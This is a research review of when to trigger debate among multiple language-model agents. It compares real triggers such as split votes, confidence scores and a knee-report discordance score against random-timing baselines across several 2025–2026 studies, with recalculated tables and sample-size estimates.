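In the knee study, clinicians approved fewer reports when debate ran without its trigger than when the specialists didn't debate at all. The differences are small, and the study gives too little information to rule out chance. If they are real, debate helped only when the discordance score triggered it. In the other experiments that allow a comparison, debate scored at most about four percentage points higher with a real trigger than with a random one.

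### Five ways to write a knee report

Ahadian and colleagues compared five configurations of their system and gave each the same structural risks, expected pain and discordance scores. The simplest filled in a report template by fixed rules, without a language model. In another, a single agent received all the numbers and wrote the report in one step. The other three used the specialist team: one without debate, one with debate whenever the trigger fired, and one with debate still active but the trigger signal "removed or randomized". All the agents ran on GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

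The blinded clinicians decided whether each report was clinically acceptable and rated its completeness, consistency, accuracy and readability. Ahadian and colleagues publish one quality score per configuration but do not explain how it relates to those four ratings.

| Configuration | Approval | Quality (1–5) | Approval compared with no debate | Quality compared with no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
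| Fixed template | – | – | – | – |
| One agent | 0.78 | 3.9 | −0.06 | −0.3 |
| Specialists without debate | 0.84 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Specialists with triggered debate | 0.88 | 4.4 | +0.04 | +0.2 |
| Specialists with debate but no real trigger | 0.82 | 4.0 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

Dividing the work among specialists raised approval by 6 points, and adding triggered debate raised it by another 4. Debate without the real trigger lowered approval by 2 points. The two kinds of debate differed by 6 points in approval and 0.4 in quality.

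These ratings suggest that extra dialogue alone did not produce the gain, since the version with untargeted dialogue did worse than the version with none.

Clinicians did not rate the template, because it contained no narrative interpretation. Fixed rules largely determine the phenotype in the debating team too, so ratings of the template would have shown how much the agents' writing adds to those rules.

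### How much harm would untargeted debate have to do?

If as many knees were debated in the control as with the real trigger, the approval rates imply something surprising about the knees that did not set off the trigger.

Suppose the trigger flags 20 of every 100 knees. Triggered debate gains 4 approvals, all among the flagged knees, or 20 points per debate. Debating 20 random knees loses 2 approvals, or 10 points per debate. At that rate, debating all 100 knees would lose 10 approvals. Since the 20 flagged knees would gain 4, the other 80 would have to lose 14, or 17.5 points each. This implied loss varies with the trigger rate but never falls below about 15 points.

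That is a lot of damage for a short exchange between two specialists who mostly agree. Agents told to debate may have invented a conflict and made the report confusing, but there are other explanations.

The control may have debated every knee. In that case, the 80 unflagged knees would have to lose only 6 approvals, or 7.5 percentage points. Alternatively, randomising the signal may have given the agents wrong scores. The clinicians saw the system's scores alongside each report, so they would have had good reason to reject a report that cited a different score, regardless of when the debate started. This explanation would contradict the statement that every configuration received the same scores.

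### Could the differences be due to chance?

Ahadian and colleagues do not say how many reports the clinicians read, how many clinicians took part, or how often each configuration debated, and they give no confidence intervals. They call the results preliminary and leave the rest of the clinician comparison to future work.

A standard formula gives the number of independent reports that each configuration would need:

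n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Comparison | Approval rates | Reports needed per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered debate and debate without the real trigger | 0.88 and 0.82 | About 550 |
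| Triggered debate and no debate | 0.88 and 0.84 | About 1,180 |
| No debate and debate without the real trigger | 0.84 and 0.82 | About 5,500 |

The most striking result, that untargeted debate was worse than none, is thus the hardest to establish.

The study was probably much smaller than this, because Ahadian and colleagues had the data needed for a discordance score for only 90 knees. All four approval rates would fit 50 ratings per configuration, with 39, 42, 44 and 41 approvals, although many other totals would round to the same figures. With 50 ratings each, triggered debate and the control would differ by three approvals, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −8 to +20 percentage points.

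Having clinicians judge every configuration on the same knees would help, because differences between patients would largely cancel out. If the verdicts on the triggered and control reports differed for 12% of knees, with 9% favouring the real trigger and 3% the control, the study would need about 260 knees. Even if every differing verdict favoured the real trigger, it would need about 130. Several clinicians could rate each report, but their ratings of the same text would not be independent evidence.

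The quality scores could be stronger evidence than the approval rates. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, about 60 reports per configuration would be enough to detect the 0.4-point gap between triggered debate and the control. Ahadian and colleagues do not give the standard deviation, so a reader can't tell whether the study came close to having enough reports.

More ratings would still not show whether debate made the reports more correct. Clinicians could check a report against the numbers in the packet, but they had no independent diagnosis to compare it with. A report that calls a painless knee "Concordant Severe" matches the numbers if the pain model predicted no pain. Debate could also raise approval by explaining the same phenotype more fully. Ahadian and colleagues do not report how often debate changed the phenotype, so we can't count how often it corrected a wrong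 one or replaced a right one.

### Demanding dissent at random times

Arman ran a much larger test of timing, using five-agent discussions. The agents discussed a false claim for four turns, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, and then received an authoritative correction. The demand for dissent came either when the monitor detected that messages had grown too similar or at random. Another condition gave the agents permanent personas, such as a sceptic and a defender of the mainstream view.

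A group counted as recovered if its messages used at least two key terms for the topic and a judge model decided that the group had accepted the correction. Each condition covered 31 claims, with ten discussions per claim.

| Condition | Interventions per discussion, GPT-4o-mini | Recovery, GPT-4o-mini | Recovery, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Random, 11.9% chance per turn | 0.87 | 52.9% | – |
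| Random, 14% chance per turn | 1.02 | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Triggered by similar messages | 1.19 | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Permanent personas | 0 | 35.8% | – |

With GPT-4o-mini, random demands for dissent gained 13.5 points, compared with 17.7 for triggered demands. This differs from the knee result, where debate without the real trigger did worse than no debate. Permanent disagreement did not help, however, and groups with fixed personas recovered less often than groups with no intervention.

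The trigger's remaining advantage over the closer random control was 4.2 points. In 53 of the 310 pairs of discussions, only the triggered group recovered, and in 40 only the random group did. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = .213). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so good timing may add nothing or quite a lot. Arman would have needed about 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

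The trigger also intervened slightly more often than the control. Each random intervention per discussion raised recovery by about 13 points, so the trigger's extra 0.17 interventions per discussion could account for roughly 2 points of the 4.2-point difference. But a smaller test of four trigger thresholds casts some doubt on this explanation. Interventions ranged from 0.81 to 1.55 per discussion and recovery from 53% to 60%, and recovery was lowest at the threshold with the most interventions. Each threshold had only 62 discussions, so these recovery rates are imprecise.

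A study can match the rates more closely. *LEASH* (2026), a study of computer-use agents that hand difficult tasks to a stronger model, measures how often the real rule hands over a task and then sets the random baselines to that rate.

In one set of 31 discussions with GPT-4o-mini, Arman's turn-by-turn records show that 15 groups recovered as soon as they received the correction, both with and without the monitor. The monitor's whole advantage came from later turns, when six more groups recovered with it and one more without it. Always requiring dissent shortly after the correction might work just as well without any monitoring, but Arman did not test this control.

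*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) made this kind of comparison in simulated conversations, using prompts meant to keep models from drifting from an assigned persona. Sending the prompts when a detector found drift did not produce steadier behaviour than sending the same prompts on a fixed schedule, and it did not reduce the number of prompts needed. One possible reason is that a detector can only respond after drift has begun.

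Neither random nor triggered dissent helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. When told to dissent, its agents usually found new reasons for the false claim. In the lemon discussion, they all accepted that lemons cured the cancer and disagreed about whether acidity, alkalinity or some other process was responsible. Of the Gemini replies to triggered interventions that Arman classified, 94% kept the false claim in this way and 2% conceded that it was wrong, compared with 24% and 49% for GPT-4o-mini. Better timing can't help much if a model responds to every demand for dissent by defending the false claim.

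Arman's trigger responds to agreement, while the knee system's responds to disagreement. A trigger based on agreement can interrupt a group that has settled on a shared mistake, which a trigger based on disagreement would miss. Arman's agents were also already talking to each other, so the trigger changed the discussion instead of starting one. The results are good evidence that random timing can keep much of an intervention's benefit, but weak evidence about whether debate should start when agents disagree.

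### Reopening a discussion when agents disagree

*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested a trigger more like the knee system's. Three agents first answered a question independently. A controller prompted them to explore other lines of reasoning if their answers differed, or if they gave the same answer but their explanations seemed to conflict. In the control condition, the controller reopened the discussion with a probability of 45%, regardless of their answers and explanations.

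The trigger made a noticeable difference for only one of three models. On 100 questions about social behaviour, each asked three times, Llama 4 Scout was 43.0% accurate with ordinary discussion, 47.7% with random reopening and 51.7% with the real trigger. For the other two models, the trigger beat random reopening by 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Kwak attributes Llama's advantage to when the controller reopened the discussion, but random reopening produced more than half of the gain. The other 4 percentage points amount to 12 answers out of 300, and Kwak does not report a significance test for that gap.

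The random control may also have reopened discussions at a different rate from the real trigger. Llama's controller reopened 42% of the social questions in the main experiment, close to the 45% in the control. On a different task, though, the controllers for the other two models reopened only 17% and 27% of the discussions. If their rates were similar on the social questions, the random control reopened far more of those two models' discussions than the trigger did.

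Kwak also tried a rule that randomly told each agent to keep its answer, revise it or explore. Across three kinds of task and three models, agents under this rule corrected 0.9% of initial majority answers that were wrong, compared with 6.1% in ordinary discussion and 13.3% with the real controller. The rule changed what the agents did as well as when they did it, so we can't attribute its poor result to bad timing alone.

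### Calculating a random control from published results

Debating a random share of the cases produces, on average, the same share of the gain from debating them all, so readers can calculate a random trigger's average score from any study that debated every case.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested two small models on 300 questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered every question three times, and the system took the most common answer unless all three differed, in which case the trigger sent the question to debate. The random scores below are calculated from the scores for voting and for debating every question.

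| Model | Vote only | Debate every question | Share debated by the trigger | Random debate at that rate | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 43.7% | 25% | 41.2% | 45.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49.0% | 47.0% | 31% | 48.4% | 50.7% |

The real trigger beat randomly triggered debate by 3.8 points for Llama and 2.3 for Ministral. Hu and colleagues also counted the answers that debate helped and hurt at each level of disagreement. Those counts suggest that fewer than 1% of random selections would do as well as the real trigger for Llama, and about 4% for Ministral. This is better evidence that a trigger selects cases well than the knee study or Arman's experiment provides.

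The trigger's practical benefit is smaller. It gained only 1.3 points over debating every question with Llama and 1.7 points over never debating with Ministral, and neither gain was statistically significant. So a trigger can choose cases better than chance and still hardly improve on a fixed policy, although with Llama it would also avoid three quarters of the debates.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) makes a similar comparison on the task of labelling how the parts of an argument relate. Debating all 2,407 cases improved 249 labels and made 236 worse, a net gain of 13. Debating the 332 cases (14%) in which the first agent was least certain improved 84 labels and made 48 worse, a net gain of 36. The same number of debates chosen at random would gain about 2 labels on average. Luck alone would very rarely produce a difference this large, though the real advantage may be smaller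 if the researchers chose the certainty cut-off after seeing these results.

These figures help explain why random timing worked so well in Arman's experiment and so poorly elsewhere. Demands for dissent helped the average GPT-4o-mini discussion, so making them at random helped too. For Ministral and the argument labels, debate fixed about as many answers as it broke, or slightly fewer, so nearly all the benefit had to come from choosing the right cases. The knee ratings also fit this pattern, if the differences between them are real.

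### Using a signal to choose who hears whom

A signal can also guide a debate that has already started. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of a model answer a question and then revise their answers over 13 further rounds. In every round, each agent read two others' responses. An uncertainty-guided rule chose which two, based on how much the answers differed and how many agents had just changed theirs. When uncertainty was low, each agent kept reading the same two neighbours. At intermediate levels it read one neighbour and one random peer, and when uncertainty was high it read two random peers. In the control, every agent read two random peers in every round.

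The guided rule was no more accurate overall than random choice in 12 comparisons across four models and three sets of questions. It scored higher in two, the same in two and lower in eight, and averaged about 0.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues did not find a consistent advantage for random choice either. Scores on the hardest questions often varied by several points between runs, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

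Another of their controls is closer to having no trigger, because it switched between the reading patterns at random, regardless of the agents' answers. With GPT-4o-mini on five sets of questions, it averaged 75.9%, compared with 76.5% for the guided rule. Stopping after the third round made more practical difference than either switching method. With random peers, stopping then scored 77.3% and used about a fifth as many tokens as the full debate.

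Even when the signal works, better choices may not improve answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage, but only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. In each round, every agent chose one other agent and read its answer. Some groups began with a record of which agents had been useful on earlier questions.

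Agents with this record consulted other evidence holders more often than agents without it, by 4.9 percentage points for one model and 4.1 for another. Their final answers were scored by how many words they shared with the correct answer. The scores changed by −1.3 points for the first model and +0.2 for the second, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

Chu and colleagues also shuffled the records, so that an agent's experience of one colleague was attached to another. Final scores with the correct records were nearly the same as with the shuffled ones for the first model and 0.7 points higher for the second, again too small a difference to be conclusive. About a third of the records about evidence holders still pointed to an evidence holder after the shuffle, so the comparison may understate how much the correct records helped.

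## Can a disagreement signal find the cases that need debate?

Split votes and low confidence can identify cases where the first answer is probably wrong, but they miss mistakes that all the agents share. Debate also doesn't correct every wrong answer. By the covariance formula, a trigger beats debating the same share of cases chosen at random only if debate helps the flagged cases more than the others. Three of the best-known systems that use such triggers have no published comparison with this random baseline, although the published results for two of them are detailed enough to calculate one.

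### Split votes

Hu and colleagues tested their vote trigger on 300 questions from the MuSiQue dataset. The trigger started a debate only when a model's three answers all differed. In the debate, two agents each gave an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator decided.

They also debated every question, so their results show what debate did at each level of disagreement. The counts of correct votes below are calculated from rounded percentages.

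| Model and votes | Questions | Right votes | Repairs | Breaks | Net | Share of wrong votes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unanimous | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 | −1 | 28% |
| Llama, two to one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 | −3 | 25% |
| Llama, all different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 | +14 | 26% |
| Ministral, unanimous | 98 | 72 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 19% |
| Ministral, two to one | 109 | 57 | 8 | 16 | −8 | 15% |
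| Ministral, all different | 93 | 18 | 14 | 9 | +5 | 19% |

Debate gained answers only where all three votes differed, which is why the trigger beat random debate at the same rate with both models.

Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but not where it is needed. The last column supports the second claim, since debate was about as likely to correct a wrong vote when the three answers agreed as when they all differed. The trigger worked because the vote was usually wrong when the answers differed, so debate had few right votes to overturn. With Ministral, debate overturned half of the 18 right votes in that group but corrected more than it overturned, because the other 75 votes were wrong.

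If the trigger mainly detects errors, something simpler than debate might fix them. When three answers all differ, the system has no majority, and a few more samples might produce one. Hu and colleagues did not test this. Their voters also did very little reasoning. Llama's three answers typically totaled 26 tokens, compared with 518 for a debate, so a single answer with written reasoning might have achieved some of the same gain.

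The trigger had a small but uncertain lead over the best fixed method, which was to debate every question for Llama and none for Ministral. The 95% confidence interval for the lead was −3.7 to +5.3 points for Llama and −1.7 to +4.0 points for Ministral. For the two models combined, the estimated lead was 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant (one-sided p = .125).

A perfect trigger would have started a debate only on the 47 questions where debate corrected Llama's answer and the 27 where it corrected Ministral's, reaching 56.0% and 58.0%. The vote trigger achieved 11% and 19% of the possible improvement over the best fixed method. Hu and colleagues tried to improve on this by training programs that also used the length of the question and its supporting text. The most complex program never triggered a debate for either model. The programs had few helpful debates to learn from,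 so this result is weak evidence about whether a larger study could find a useful pattern.

### Confidence in the first answer

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes DOWN, a system that decides whether to start a debate after a single answer, whereas a vote trigger needs several. DOWN averages the probabilities that a language model assigned to the tokens in its first response and keeps the answer if the average exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. Otherwise, two more agents answer the question, and all three revise their answers after reading each other's responses and confidence scores. If the token probabilities are unavailable, DOWN prompts the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

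DOWN made between 1.0 and 3.2 model calls per question on average, compared with six when every question was debated. But Eo and colleagues did not compare DOWN's trigger with a random one. In one test on 229 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.74% both when it never debated and when it always did. Debating a random selection of the questions would therefore also average 70.74%, however many were selected. DOWN's trigger scored 71.18%, one more correct answer.

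The debaters also use the confidence scores as evidence, just as debaters in the knee system use the discordance score. When Eo and colleagues hid the scores from the debaters but kept the trigger, accuracy fell to 68.12%, lower than with no debate.

They also added the trigger to the debate methods of Liang et al. and Du et al. The random scores in this table are calculated from the single-agent and full-debate results on the same 229 questions.

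| Model and debate method | One agent | Debate every question | Share debated | Random debate at that rate | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Liang and colleagues | 80.3% | 79.0% | 40% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Du and colleagues | 80.3% | 80.3% | 31% | 80.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Liang and colleagues | 78.4% | 73.8% | 48% | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Du and colleagues | 78.4% | 79.9% | 54% | 79.2% | 79.5% |

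The trigger beat random debate by less than a point in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it led by 3.1 points, or seven questions, but some of that lead may come from better first answers. In the main experiment, DOWN with Llama 3.3 70B got five more StrategyQA questions right than a single agent, although its average number of calls implies that it debated only three. Three debates can add at most three right answers, so DOWN's first answers must have been better than the single agent's, perhaps because of a different prompt.

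Averaging a model's confidence over a whole response can hide uncertainty about the answer, because most words in an explanation are easy to predict. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LASE, that checks only the tokens in the final answer. LASE starts a debate if any of these tokens had a low probability or was chosen from many plausible alternatives. A critic then attacks the lead agent's solution, and the lead agent revises it. If the lead agent is still uncertain, a second agent offers hints, and a third can step in after that.

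On 500 competition maths problems, LASE raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 80.0% to 87.2%. A vote over seven samples scored 86.4% and used almost five times as many tokens. Low confidence was also a good sign of error. Across two models, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.50.

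It is less clear that low confidence identified the problems that debate would help with. On the same problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% alone, 74.1% when the threshold sent 21% of problems to debate, and 75.1% when a higher threshold sent 43%. Doubling the number of debates roughly doubled the gain, so debate doesn't seem to have helped the less confident answers more than the somewhat more confident ones. But one percentage point is only five problems here, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

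LASE leaves the answers it doesn't debate unchanged, so its whole gain comes from the debated cases. Yoa and colleagues conclude that their trigger must be finding the right cases, but the gain would come from the debated cases with any trigger, including a random one. Their "random" runs randomised only the order of the supporting agents, and the confidence trigger still decided when to call on them. The paper also doesn't report LASE's accuracy when the full procedure runs on every problem, so readers can't calculate how a random trigger would have done.

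*From Argument Components to Graphs*, the study of how statements in student essays relate, used the model's self-reported confidence. An agent estimated the probabilities that one statement supported another, attacked it or had no bearing on it, and the pair was flagged for debate if the highest of the three was 0.70 or lower. Subtracting the results for flagged pairs from the totals given earlier shows that debate improved 165 labels for unflagged pairs and worsened 188.

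Debate was nevertheless riskier for the flagged pairs, worsening 14% of their labels compared with 9% of the others, but it was still worthwhile because it improved 25% of the flagged labels and only 8% of the rest. In Llama's votes, by contrast, debate did the least damage when the answers disagreed most. *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models judge whether answers were right, also found that disagreement can be risky. When its agents initially disagreed, wrong peers persuaded the correct agent to change its verdict in 35–40% of cases. All the damage came from these initial disagreements, because a unanimous first verdict ended the debate.

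Stated confidence can also make a trigger hard to adjust. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%, evidently because the agent had given a third of all pairs a confidence in that range. Macro-F1 fell from 0.585 to 0.571. The researchers chose 0.70 after seeing the test results, so another set of essays might need a different threshold.

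### A classifier that looks for hesitation

Fan and colleagues found that models often gave high confidence scores to wrong answers, sometimes higher than to right ones. Their system, iMAD, therefore looks for signs of doubt in the text. It first asks a single agent to explain its answer, argue for a plausible alternative, and rate its confidence in both. A program then extracts 41 features from the response, including hedging words, contrasts, readability and the type of question. A small neural network uses these features and the agent's confidence to calculate a score between 0 and 1, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7.

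Fan and colleagues trained this network on two sets of questions and tested it on six others. They did not test a random trigger, but they report how debate would have affected both the questions iMAD skipped and those it flagged. The random scores below are calculated from those results. The last three sets contain questions about images.

| Questions | One agent | Debate every question | Share debated | Random debate at that rate | iMAD |
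|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 13.5% | 77.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 7.5% | 87.0% | 89.2% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 21.9% | 72.4% | 84.8% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 4.4% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 7.2% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 10.1% | 86.3% | 90.8% |

iMAD beat random debate on all six sets, by 1.9 to 12.4 points. It also used far fewer tokens than debating everything, with savings of 68% on MedQA and 70% on GSM8K. On MedQA, it saved tokens without a meaningful change in accuracy. On GSM8K, it was also 8.4 points more accurate than full debate, because it avoided most of the debates that would have spoiled a right answer. iMAD's debates repaired 16.2% of the GSM8K answers and broke 2.7%, compared with 19.1% and 14.0% for full debate. On MedQA, they repaired 7.1% and broke 1.7%.

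The network flagged wrong answers that debate would repair more often than those debate would leave wrong. The rates were 60% and 9% on MedQA, and 85% and 28% on GSM8K. This is surprising because the training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right, not whether debate could fix it. Fan and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer with fluent, coherent reasoning shows little hesitation and is also hard to correct through debate. If so, signs of hesitation would provide information that the split votes on MuSiQue did not.

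The 512-token limit that Fan and colleagues set on responses may explain the GSM8K result, because it could have left some answers unfinished or badly formatted. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 71.3% on these school maths problems, although Yoa and colleagues found that the same model solved 88.4% of a set of variations on them. A program that measures features of the text could easily spot unfinished or badly formatted answers, and almost any second attempt could repair them. The gains on the other five sets are smaller but harder to explain this way. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit, and with self-revision in place of debate, would show how well the network can predict when debate helps.

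### Mistakes that nobody disputes

On MuSiQue, debate repaired 47 wrong votes for Llama, but 31 of them (66%) were on questions that the trigger skips because at least two of the three answers matched. Hu and colleagues describe all 31 as unanimous but wrong in their abstract, but their table shows that 17 (36% of the 47) were unanimous and 14 were split two to one. For Ministral, the trigger missed 13 of 27 repairs, and only five of those 13 votes were unanimous.

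A more sensitive trigger could catch the two-to-one votes, but it would also let debate overturn more correct answers. If Llama had debated whenever any answer differed, it would have gained 11 correct answers instead of 14, and Ministral would have lost three instead of gaining five. No trigger based on disagreement can catch unanimous errors. Llama was unanimously wrong on 61 of the 300 questions, so such a trigger could not have raised its accuracy above about 80%, even if every debate had ended in the right answer.

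Agreement among samples shows how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, three samples will all repeat it 73% of the time, as often as they would repeat a right answer given 90% of the time. Taking ten samples lowers the chance of unanimity to 35%, but it does so for right answers too, so the trigger would also start many more unnecessary debates.

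Such consistent mistakes are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined results in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was this consistent in 62% of the results and wrong in 36% of those, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. In a comparison of prompts, asking the smaller model to reason step by step reduced the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

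These models date from 2025. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but errors they repeated every time stayed as common or became more common. If that continues, disagreement will reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve.

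Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another. These rates were roughly double the baseline or higher, and more accurate models matched more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating rough quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, so choosing models from different developers would not have solved the problem.

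A larger and more varied group can at least expose more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That includes about nine out of ten questions the vote got wrong, and a trigger that responded to any dissent would have flagged all of those.

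Flagging the questions that the majority got wrong would not be enough to correct them. The dissenting model would often have to persuade a large majority, and in Hao and colleagues' experiments, the only agent with the right answer usually gave it up. A trigger sensitive enough to respond to one dissenter in 15 would also flag many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

The system also has to measure disagreement before the agents talk. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate removed nearly all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one vote with a verifier's corrected some errors before the debate but none afterwards, because a single vote can't overturn a unanimous group. A trigger that continues the debate only while the agents disagree could therefore stop it when they have settled on a mistake.

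Finding unanimous errors requires a signal that doesn't depend on disagreement. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then choose whether to change or keep it. Llama chose to change its answer on all 127 unanimous questions, including the 66 it had answered correctly, so its choices couldn't help identify which answers were wrong. Asking for a reason for doubt may have caused this, and Hu and colleagues did not try asking for a reason to keep the answer.

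Debating every unanimous case is not an easy solution either. Yoa and colleagues report that when the lead agent was confident but wrong, supporting agents running on the same model often shared its blind spots and endorsed the mistake. On MuSiQue, debating the unanimous questions lost both models slightly more correct answers than it gained them.

An outside measurement, such as the discordance score, has a better chance of exposing a shared mistake. Designers can estimate what any signal misses by also running debates on a random sample of unflagged cases with known answers. If those debates correct many more answers than they make wrong, the signal is missing cases that need debate.
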